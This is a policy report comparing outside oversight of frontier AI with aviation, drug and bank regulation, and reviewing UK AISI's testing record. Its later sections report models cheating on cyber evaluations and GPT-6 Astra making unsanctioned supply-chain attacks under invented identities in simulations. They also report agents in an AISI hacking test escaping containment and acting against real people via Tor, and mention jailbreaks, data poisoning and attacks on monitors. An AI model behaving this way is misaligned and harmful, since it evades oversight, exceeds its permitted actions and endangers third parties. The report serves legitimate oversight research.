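METR's published work is some evidence against simple favouritism, because an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's risk report "far from adequate". The evidence is not conclusive, since METR has still accepted Anthropic's main conclusion each time. Other critics suspect that METR may instead exaggerate risks because of its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophes. Adding competent evaluators with different backgrounds would help with both kinds of bias.

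The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic also uses Accenture as an evaluator, and the two companies have had a commercial partnership since 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to business customers. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models, which would replace evaluators friendly to a company with its direct competitors.

### The Accord's deadlines

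AI companies have promised the US government that they will hire outside evaluators. On 29 September 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that Trump described as "almost a constitution", according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

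Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors might apply.

Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had raised a deeper problem a few days before the signing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do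 well on them. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that other researchers can argue over it and develop better standards.

Auditors don't need to wait for that science to check who has access to model weights, whether staff respond to alerts and whether a company followed its own rules before a release. But a company could pass such an audit even if its monitoring system, when operated correctly, fails to detect dangerous behaviour. If the January standards cover only internal controls, a clean audit will show that a company follows its procedures but will be weak evidence that its models are safe.

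### A standards body run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to write standards themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

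The companies based the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told the companies to reach their own consensus, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李).

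Without a government role, SAFA would lack much of what gives FINRA its authority. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can discipline FINRA itself. A frontier company could presumably leave SAFA if it disliked a rule, and SAFA's founders have not said what enforcement powers it would have.

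SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. Certification could change evaluators' incentives the most. An evaluator that offends Anthropic might now lose access to Anthropic, but under SAFA it could lose its certification and therefore access to all three founding companies. If the companies control certification, even evaluators with no financial ties to them would have a reason to avoid offending them.

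The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. 李 reports that some members doubt CAISSI has enough resources and want to add to the tests it already runs. More testing would be welcome, but a well-funded industry body could make it easier for Congress to keep CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year.

SAFA would also write the standards that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, although SAFA could include them if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the founders would set rules that smaller competitors can't meet. Others might fear that the rules would require only what the founders already do. Both could happen at once if the requirements were expensive paperwork that did little for safety.

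The reported candidates for its leadership show how few people could fill these roles. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review, was on the list for scientific adviser. So was Christiano, who advises CAISSI and sits on the OpenAI foundation's board. Some people on the wider list had not been approached, and there is no evidence that the list affected METR's work. But if Barnes took such a post, METR would be reviewing companies that had helped appoint its founder.

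### A government benchmark made by a company

CAISSI has also tried having a company build a test for the government. In October 2026, the data and testing company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership with CAISSI that began in February 2025. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Most earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

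Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models generally answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. With 600 questions, the margin of error on that top score is about four percentage points either way, so the test can distinguish a leading model from a typical one. The models often rated the danger of questions differently from experts. Even when models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

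These results are more useful for finding weak safeguards than for estimating danger. A high score shows that a model can answer some chemistry questions. To learn how much the model would help a novice, testers would have to compare novices who have it with novices who don't.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale provided the capacity to build the test. Scale's head of policy said that officials must analyse the results and decide what to do about them. Under this type of agreement, a federal agency may provide staff and facilities but may not pay its partner. That suits a centre with little money, but it meant Scale needed its own reasons to take part. Scale also builds tests for private clients, and in 2025 Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of the company. The test questions are secret, so CAISI must either trust Scale to keep them from Meta and other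 developers or check for itself.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a more ambitious role for private bodies in *Regulatory Markets*. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate at which a model's safeguards may fail. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve those outcomes. AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. The government would check the results and suspend the licence of any regulator that fell short.

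The proposal addresses several dependencies in government testing. AI companies would fund oversight through fees, so private regulators could offer salaries closer to what those companies pay. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways to test models, which matters because, according to Cotra, the field has no settled methods. Unlike METR, they would have legal authority, because an AI company could not operate without a private regulator.

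Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes an optional system in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify companies. People harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified company's model could not sue the company over that misuse. This protection could attract companies that would fight a mandatory scheme, but it would also make a lenient certificate more valuable. Clark and Ball both now work for frontier companies, so each proposal has a supporter in the industry it would affect.

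AI companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Both schemes rely on the government to notice this and revoke that regulator's licence, which would be slow with so few frontier models. Suppose a careful regulator wrongly passes 5% of the models it examines and a careless one wrongly passes 20%. Even if the government rechecked every model perfectly, it would need about 75 models from each regulator to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart by the usual statistical standard. If each regulator examined 15 models a year, that would take five years.

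Officials could find out sooner how well private regulators test models by giving each regulator a model with a hidden fault and seeing which ones found it. To build such a model, the government would need experts who know how dangerous behaviour can go undetected in a test. It could hire them or borrow them from federally funded research centres. It would need fewer experts than if it tested every model itself, but it would face a new information gap, because each private regulator would know more than the government about the quality of its own tests.

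Stein and colleagues would give private firms a smaller role. The firms would run black-box tests and do most security audits and checks on how companies govern themselves, but public bodies would take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests. That could require hundreds of staff in the United States or the EU, whereas the regulatory market is meant partly to spare the government from building such a workforce.

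Stein and colleagues expect sensitive information to be a reason for public testing, and METR's experience provides evidence for and against this view. Anthropic gave METR, a private nonprofit, deep access to its research within weeks of promising to do so. But attackers targeted METR twice in 2026, first stealing a key for using public models and later probing its systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information.

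The November cuts are a better argument for a public role. Anthropic may have been right that the missing evidence would help its competitors, but that doesn't justify withholding it from a government tester bound to secrecy. METR could tell the public that it agreed with Anthropic about the risk, but a public body with the same access could have shown the evidence to ministers, who could then have disagreed about the risk.

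## What delegated oversight has done in aviation, medicines and banking

Like AI companies, aircraft makers, drug companies and banks know more about their products than the officials who oversee them. In the United States, the aviation regulator lets manufacturers' employees do much of its checking. The drug regulator employs its own reviewers, but drug companies pay for much of their work. Bank supervisors have stationed their own staff inside the largest banks. All three systems have much longer records than the oversight of frontier AI, and each has had serious, well-documented problems.

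### Boeing employees who act for the government

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that the factory and each finished aircraft need separate approval. A manufacturer that modifies an old design can apply for an amended type certificate, which requires a less complete investigation. Boeing did this for the 737 MAX, a version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967.

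The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking. They stay on the company's payroll but are supposed to act for the FAA when they decide whether a part meets the rules. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years and set up the present programme in 2005. It intended company staff to approve low-risk, well-understood designs while its own engineers concentrated on new or safety-critical ones. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

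The FAA delegated more of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the design, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%.

### The flight-control software on the 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

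The table compares what people at Boeing knew with what reached the FAA. It is based mainly on the House Transportation Committee report, which Democratic staff wrote using about 600,000 pages of records.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes over 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and finds the result "catastrophic" | Boeing does not report the test, and no rule requires it to |
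| June 2013 | Employees plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because a "new function" could mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agrees | Early briefings present MCAS as a change to the older system |
| December 2015 | An authorised representative asks colleagues whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | The concern does not reach the FAA |
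| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that lets MCAS act at lower speeds and move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 | An official who does not know of the redesign lets Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submits two safety analyses that cover MCAS | Officials accept one and send the other back for corrections, then delegate the final approval of both to Boeing |

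The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered the plane's MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing denies hiding the software. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA and called it "new", and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version during test flights. This is at least partly right. A government watchdog found, according to Courthouse News, that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the changes, but the engineers who certified the aircraft and the officials who set pilot training said they did not. Describing MCAS as part of the older system was also technically accurate. A regulator can therefore receive mostly true statements about a product and still not understand it, if the statements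 go to different people and nobody has to combine them.

The authorised representatives were supposed to prevent this. At least one saw the danger of relying on a single sensor and raised it inside the company, but had no duty to tell the FAA. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including one about the MAX's rudder cables. The specialists already had the information they needed in those cases, so better information would not have helped.

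In December 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after a second crash, when China, the EU and Canada had already done so.

The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, concluded in an audit that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The OIG blamed the process, which dealt poorly with new technology in old designs and did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

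### Aviation's good record

Flying also became much safer while regulators delegated. Deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over the 20 years to 2018. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines carried billions of passengers, and one died in an accident. These figures are evidence against the claim that delegation is bound to fail. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too, because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best.

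The figures do not show that delegation caused the improvement, since better engines, pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation all contributed. They also exclude the MAX crashes, because both airlines were foreign. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, the acting head of the FAA could still tell an audience that there had been "one fatality in 10 years". The House Transportation Committee report argues that the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent, and that they came to equate compliance with safety.

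Delegation seems to work well for the parts of an aircraft that engineers have understood for decades. These make up most of any aircraft, so delegation usually does little harm. MCAS was the exception because it depended on an assumption about how quickly surprised pilots would react. The figure in federal guidelines was four seconds, but Boeing's own test had shown that a pilot could take more than ten.

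### What Congress changed in 2020

Before the crashes, Congress had wanted more delegation. A law passed in 2018 told the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of its power to delegate. Elias notes that the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 repealed two of that law's main provisions on this. The new law kept delegation but put limits on it. The House Transportation Committee Democrats' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary* (2020) lists the main changes:

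- The FAA may not delegate the approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA, airlines and pilots about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The fine for failing to do so is up to $1 million.
- The FAA must approve each new authorised representative who works on aircraft design. Neither the company nor the agency may stop representatives and FAA staff from talking to each other.
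- Supervisors at makers of large aircraft who harass or threaten a representative face a fine, and representatives must report any interference.
- New FAA employees may not oversee a former employer for a year, and certification staff who leave may not represent a company they oversaw before the agency for two years.

Congress also authorised $27 million a year for the FAA to recruit and keep engineers and other specialists. That is more than two and a half times the whole budget of the US government's AI testing centre.

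Problems continued after the reforms. In January 2024 a panel came off a 737 MAX in mid-flight. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, reports that a later audit found weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw Boeing's production. These faults were in production rather than design approval, so they are not evidence against the new limits on delegating design approval.

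The FAA took over the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022, but has since returned this work to Boeing. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors took weekly turns. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the two groups' findings were similar and that the FAA therefore let Boeing resume all of these inspections in July 2026. Comparing Boeing's results with its own gave the FAA a much better basis for trust than Boeing's assurances. But Boeing knew about the comparison, so its inspectors had a reason to be unusually careful, and the comparison could not reveal a fault that both groups missed.

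### Fees and deadlines in drug review

Drug companies run and pay for the trials of their own medicines, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends on them for nearly all its evidence. But it gets this evidence on much better terms than AISI does. A company needs the FDA's permission to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States, so the agency knows that a trial exists before anyone has seen the results, and the company would find it hard to hide one that went badly. The company must also hand over data on individual patients, which the agency's own doctors and statisticians reanalyse. If they are not convinced, the FDA can refuse approval, and the company cannot sell the drug.

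The best-known refusal of a drug shows how much the details of the power to refuse matter. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In late 1961 doctors in other countries linked the drug to severe birth defects, and in 1962 the company gave up its application. Congress changed the law that year so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA had approved it.

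Companies began to pay for drug reviews in 1992, when reviews were slow and the FDA was short of staff. In the 2025 financial year, a company paid about $4.3 million to submit an application that included clinical data. Such fees have recently covered a little under half of the FDA's total budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human medicines. A company owes the fee even if the FDA rejects its drug, so the company can't punish a rejection by withholding payment.

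The industry as a whole has more influence. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with companies over how it will use the money. The agency has promised to complete most reviews by a deadline, normally ten months for a standard drug and six for an urgent one (for most new drugs, counted from 60 days after the application). The fees have therefore bought companies faster reviews, which raises the question of whether the drugs patients take have become less safe as a result.

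von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief on how AI regulators can learn from industry, states that the FDA's dependence on fees has gone with faster approvals and more withdrawals of unsafe drugs, but gives no figures. A 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, offers some support. About 3% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees later left the market for safety reasons, compared with about 5% of those approved in the eight years after. The FDA approves only a few dozen new drugs a year, so the difference amounts to a handful of drugs and could easily be chance.

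Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested the effect of deadlines more directly in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that after the deadlines were introduced, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. They then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
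|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinues a form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The estimated effects are large but very imprecise. If 2% of other drugs were eventually withdrawn, the rate for drugs approved just before a deadline would be about 10% under the first estimate, but the data would be compatible with anything from 2.6% to 36%.

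FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors and that corrected figures did not support its conclusion. Carpenter's team defended the finding. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. The researchers could not assign deadlines at random in either study. Difficult drugs may take reviewers right up to the deadline and also be more dangerous, which would produce some of the same pattern even if reviewers did not rush. The studies are decent evidence that deadlines can reduce the quality of reviews, but not that user fees made medicines less safe overall. Fees also paid for more reviewers, and patients benefited from getting good drugs sooner.

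Deadlines are a greater danger in AI testing than in drug review. A drug stays off the market until the FDA's reviewers finish, even if they miss their deadline, but a company can release a model before AISI has finished testing it. AISI also lacks the power Kelsey had to restart the review period.

### Examiners who work inside banks

Bank supervisors solved the problem of access long ago. They have a legal right to see a bank's records, and at the largest American banks they have kept teams of examiners on site for years at a time. The examiners work for the government or a regional Federal Reserve Bank, so they do not have the divided role of Boeing's representatives, but they spend much of their working lives with the people they supervise.

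After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why the bank's supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed staff and delivered a confidential report in August 2009. It found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw and not forceful enough in pursuing problems. One interviewee, describing examiners' relationship with a bank, reported seeing "the capture set in" "within three weeks". Supervisors needed a steady flow of information from the banks and believed that avoiding confrontation would help them get it. Staff were also reluctant to disagree with their superiors.

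The report relied on interviews after a disaster, when people may exaggerate how clearly they had seen the problem. It also didn't compare examiners inside banks with a similar group outside them. Even so, supervisors with a legal right to information behaved as if they depended on the banks' goodwill. The EU AI Office could easily develop the same habit, because a company that must answer a question can still answer it slowly and unhelpfully.

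Regulators usually rotate examiners to limit their personal loyalty to the companies they supervise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, moves the lead examiner at each large bank about every five years. Each new examiner has to learn how the bank works. If that takes six months, it takes up a tenth of a five-year posting but half of a one-year posting. Rotation might waste less knowledge in AI, because what an examiner knows about a company's models goes out of date quickly. But there are so few frontier companies that an examiner would soon have worked with all of them.

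The evidence for rotating agencies is better than the evidence for rotating individuals. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two supervisors treated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient. The gap between state and federal examiners may partly reflect the states' closeness to local banks and partly differences in staff. Without the rotation, a lenient state supervisor could have argued that its banks were better run. British and American AI testers could make a similar comparison if each tested the same model before seeing the other's results, but they can't when they test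 jointly.

Access and rotation are not enough if supervisors don't act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they identified.

METR's team inside Anthropic resembles resident bank examiners, but it has no legal right to be there and so has more reason to avoid confrontation. However, METR publishes its reviews. Bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, so a supervisor's leniency may go unnoticed until the bank fails.

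A long period without failures is also less reassuring in banking than in aviation. No federally insured American bank failed in 2005 or 2006, and 140 failed in 2009. Flights are numerous and mostly independent of one another, so millions of safe ones are evidence that the next will be safe. Banks had taken similar risks on house prices, and their good results lasted only until prices fell. Frontier AI is probably closer to banking, because companies use similar methods to train and monitor their models, and a method that works on today's models may fail at several companies at about the same time as their models become more capable.

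### Four conditions compared with frontier AI

The table compares the three industries with frontier AI on four conditions that could make a regulator less dependent on companies.

| | Settled test methods | Power to block a product | Funding independent of the industry | Experts outside the regulated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Yes for structures and engines, less so for new software and pilots' reactions | Yes, before sale and afterwards | Mostly, through taxes | Some, in airlines, the armed forces, NASA and universities |
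| Medicines | Yes, mainly randomised trials | Yes, before sale and afterwards | No, companies pay nearly half of the FDA's budget | Many, in hospitals and universities |
| Banking | Yes for accounts and capital, less so for new financial products | Partly; supervisors can restrict or close a bank, but most products need no approval | Mixed; the Federal Reserve has its own income, but other supervisors charge banks | Many, in accountancy, universities and thousands of smaller banks |
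| Frontier AI | No | In the EU, only under certain conditions; in Britain, no; in the United States, no formal power to approve models | Mostly, though companies supply access and sometimes free queries | Few, mainly in universities and nonprofits |

Independent funding explains little of this record. Taxes, mainly on tickets and fuel, provide most of the FAA's money, and American manufacturers do not normally pay it to certify their designs. Von Knebel nevertheless attributes the MAX disasters partly to the FAA's growing dependence on manufacturers' fees. The FDA depends on fees, yet it does far more of its own checking. Frontier AI testers already have public funding, which is the condition they best meet but also the one that seems to have mattered least. The amount of funding may matter more than its source, since the FAA delegated so much partly because it was short of engineers.

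The power to block a product mattered greatly in the case of thalidomide. But it is useless if officials do not recognise the danger, as with MCAS before the first crash, or do not act on it, as with MCAS afterwards. Even if AISI had been able to delay a release, it would still have needed to know which result justified a delay.

The lack of settled test methods is probably frontier AI's most serious disadvantage. The FDA can judge a company's trial because both sides know what a good trial looks like. The FAA's delegation went wrong over MCAS, a feature of the 737 MAX for which the standard assumptions did not hold. Von Knebel points out that traditional regulation assumed fairly stable technologies, and a frontier model is new in more respects than the MAX was. Routine tasks, such as checking who has access to a model's weights, resemble work the FAA can safely delegate. Judging whether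 a model would deceive its developers is more like judging MCAS. A rule like the one Congress wrote in 2020 would keep that judgment with the government until officials had tested the company's assumptions themselves.

But a government can keep a judgment for itself only if it can find people to make it. The FDA can recruit a cardiologist who has treated patients for 20 years and never worked for a drug company. After the MAX crashes, the FAA could ask NASA and other countries' aviation authorities to help review its work, and their experts concluded that the FAA should have treated MCAS as new. Far fewer people outside the frontier companies have trained a model of similar capability, and no foreign regulator has many more of them to lend.

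## What public testing teams have achieved in Britain and the United States

Britain has gone further than any other country in hiring its own experts to test frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times as much money as its American counterpart, CAISI, although most frontier companies are American. The two governments have also treated their testers very differently. Neither body can compel a company to do anything, so their records give some idea of what money and people can achieve without legal powers.

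### Money and people

| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | "Tiny", according to ABC News |
| Work completed | Over 30 models tested by December 2025 | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Publication | Regular, though it keeps much of its research private | Halted in June 2026 |
| Heads since April 2026 | Adam Beaumont, then Henry de Zoete | Collin Burns, Chris Fall, then Arvind Raman (acting) |

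ABC News gives no headcount for CAISI, but its $10 million budget sets a rough limit. At the top normal federal salary of about $197,000, that would pay for about 50 people and leave nothing for computers, secure rooms or model queries. AISI's technical team has roughly tripled since May 2024, when it reported more than 30 researchers. If 100 of its technical staff earned AISI's highest advertised salary, their pay and pensions would total about £17 million, or a quarter of AISI's budget, leaving the rest for computing, research grants, contractors and other staff.

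In May 2026, The New York Times put government funding for AISI at £360 million. This is five and a half times AISI's annual budget, so it probably covers several years. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, which would raise AISI's annual budget to about £106 million if spread over three years.

The same package includes £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab will not regulate either company, but it may well discover that one of their models makes biological attacks easier. It would then be depending on that model's developer for much of its computing.

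In 2026 AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power changed their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. A small budget can therefore make a team's results less accurate as well as fewer. CAISI has still done a good deal of testing with very few resources. It has carried out more than 40 evaluations, while AISI has tested more than 30 models, though these counts are not directly comparable because one model can go through several evaluations.

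### Two years of test results

For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies. It first published a broad selection of them in December 2025, in its Frontier AI Trends Report. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises that report.

AISI measured hacking ability with tasks sorted into four levels by how much skill and experience a human would need. Models completed 9% of the apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. Testers have also learned to get more out of each model, which may explain part of the measured rise.

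AISI wrote private sets of biology and chemistry questions on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model first beat the biology experts in 2024, and later models scored far higher than they did. AISI warns that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful as an experienced colleague in a laboratory, so it also tests whether models can write protocols and work out why an experiment failed.

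AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but an expert needed about 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in the second of two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. Several hours of work would deter a casual user but not a determined group. Biological misuse is also among the best-defended areas, so the figure is weak evidence about safeguards elsewhere.

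Expert hours may soon be a poor measure of a safeguard's strength. In February 2026 AISI published an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, a criminal may need only some computing time to break a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* also reports that the strength of safeguards varies wildly and depends mostly on how much effort the company has put into them. A single company could hardly have found this, because it rarely gets to test its competitors' models before release. However, AISI did not name the two models in its 40-fold comparison. Naming the weaker one would have put pressure on its developer, but might also have made that developer less willing to offer its next model for testing.

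### What companies changed, and whether they already knew

AISI's clearest practical success has been in improving companies' safeguards. Anthropic restructured part of its defences after government testers found a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI fixed several weaknesses that AISI reported. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities while working with the two companies on biological safeguards.

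The companies' repairs are good evidence that AISI found weaknesses they had missed, because a company that already knew of a serious jailbreak would probably have fixed it before inviting a government to test its model. The repairs are weaker evidence that the public became safer, since AISI kept finding jailbreaks in later models. Independent researchers might also have found some of the same weaknesses, though probably more slowly and without access to unreleased safeguards.

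Some of AISI's work addressed questions that were then unanswered. AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to run what Beaumont calls the largest study to date of data poisoning. In this kind of attack, someone plants documents in a model's training data to give it a hidden behaviour. The study suggested that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. The finding was useful to every developer, but AISI produced it with a company it also tests.

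AISI has also begun to examine controls inside companies. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use on their own models. METR has done similar work at Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's work gives a public body some view of how companies supervise models internally, although the companies still decide which systems it may attack.

### The 2026 model evaluations

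AISI's best-known results of 2026 concern hacking. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step attacks, and by the end of the year AISI needed a harder test.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, introduced Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The designers listed likely threats and reviewed the network's security, as a careful company would, so a model had to find a weakness they had missed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with them. It is a better guide to what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

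In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating may inflate these scores by crediting a model with a skill it has not shown, so testers have to read records of what the model did as well as count its successes. AISI has released software to help with this that other evaluators can also use.

### GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, rather than its capabilities, may be the best example of a public team finding something that a company's published results had not shown. Before the model's release, AISI gave it hacking challenges in simulated environments and checked whether it attacked targets outside the challenge. Other language models generated the environments, including the responses to Astra's actions, so nothing Astra did reached a real system. AISI also turned off the classifiers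 that would normally block such behaviour, to see what Astra would attempt.

In simulations, GPT-6 Astra made a range of attacks that nobody had asked for, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It invented identities and tried to carry out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that many others use, by getting malicious code into open-source projects. Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

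OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports the opposite trend. In the company's own alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of a company's tests are office tasks and 10% are hacking tasks. The old model breaks the rules in 10% of the office tasks and 15% of the hacking tasks, and the new one in 4% and 29%. The overall rate falls from 10.5% to 6.5%, even though the new model breaks the rules almost twice as often in hacking tasks.

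OpenAI may have seen the same behaviour in its own tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a section on AISI's alignment tests, and AISI published its own account on 28 September. Someone who had only OpenAI's overall figure would have concluded that Astra behaved better than its predecessor and might not have asked about hacking.

The main weakness of AISI's finding is that it comes from a simulation. A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may take more or fewer risks than it would on the real internet. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a closed test environment on its own research platform, and the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. AISI still had a strong reason to use simulations, because two months before it published the Astra results, agents in one of its tests had attacked real people.

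### The agents that AISI failed to contain

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents in a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

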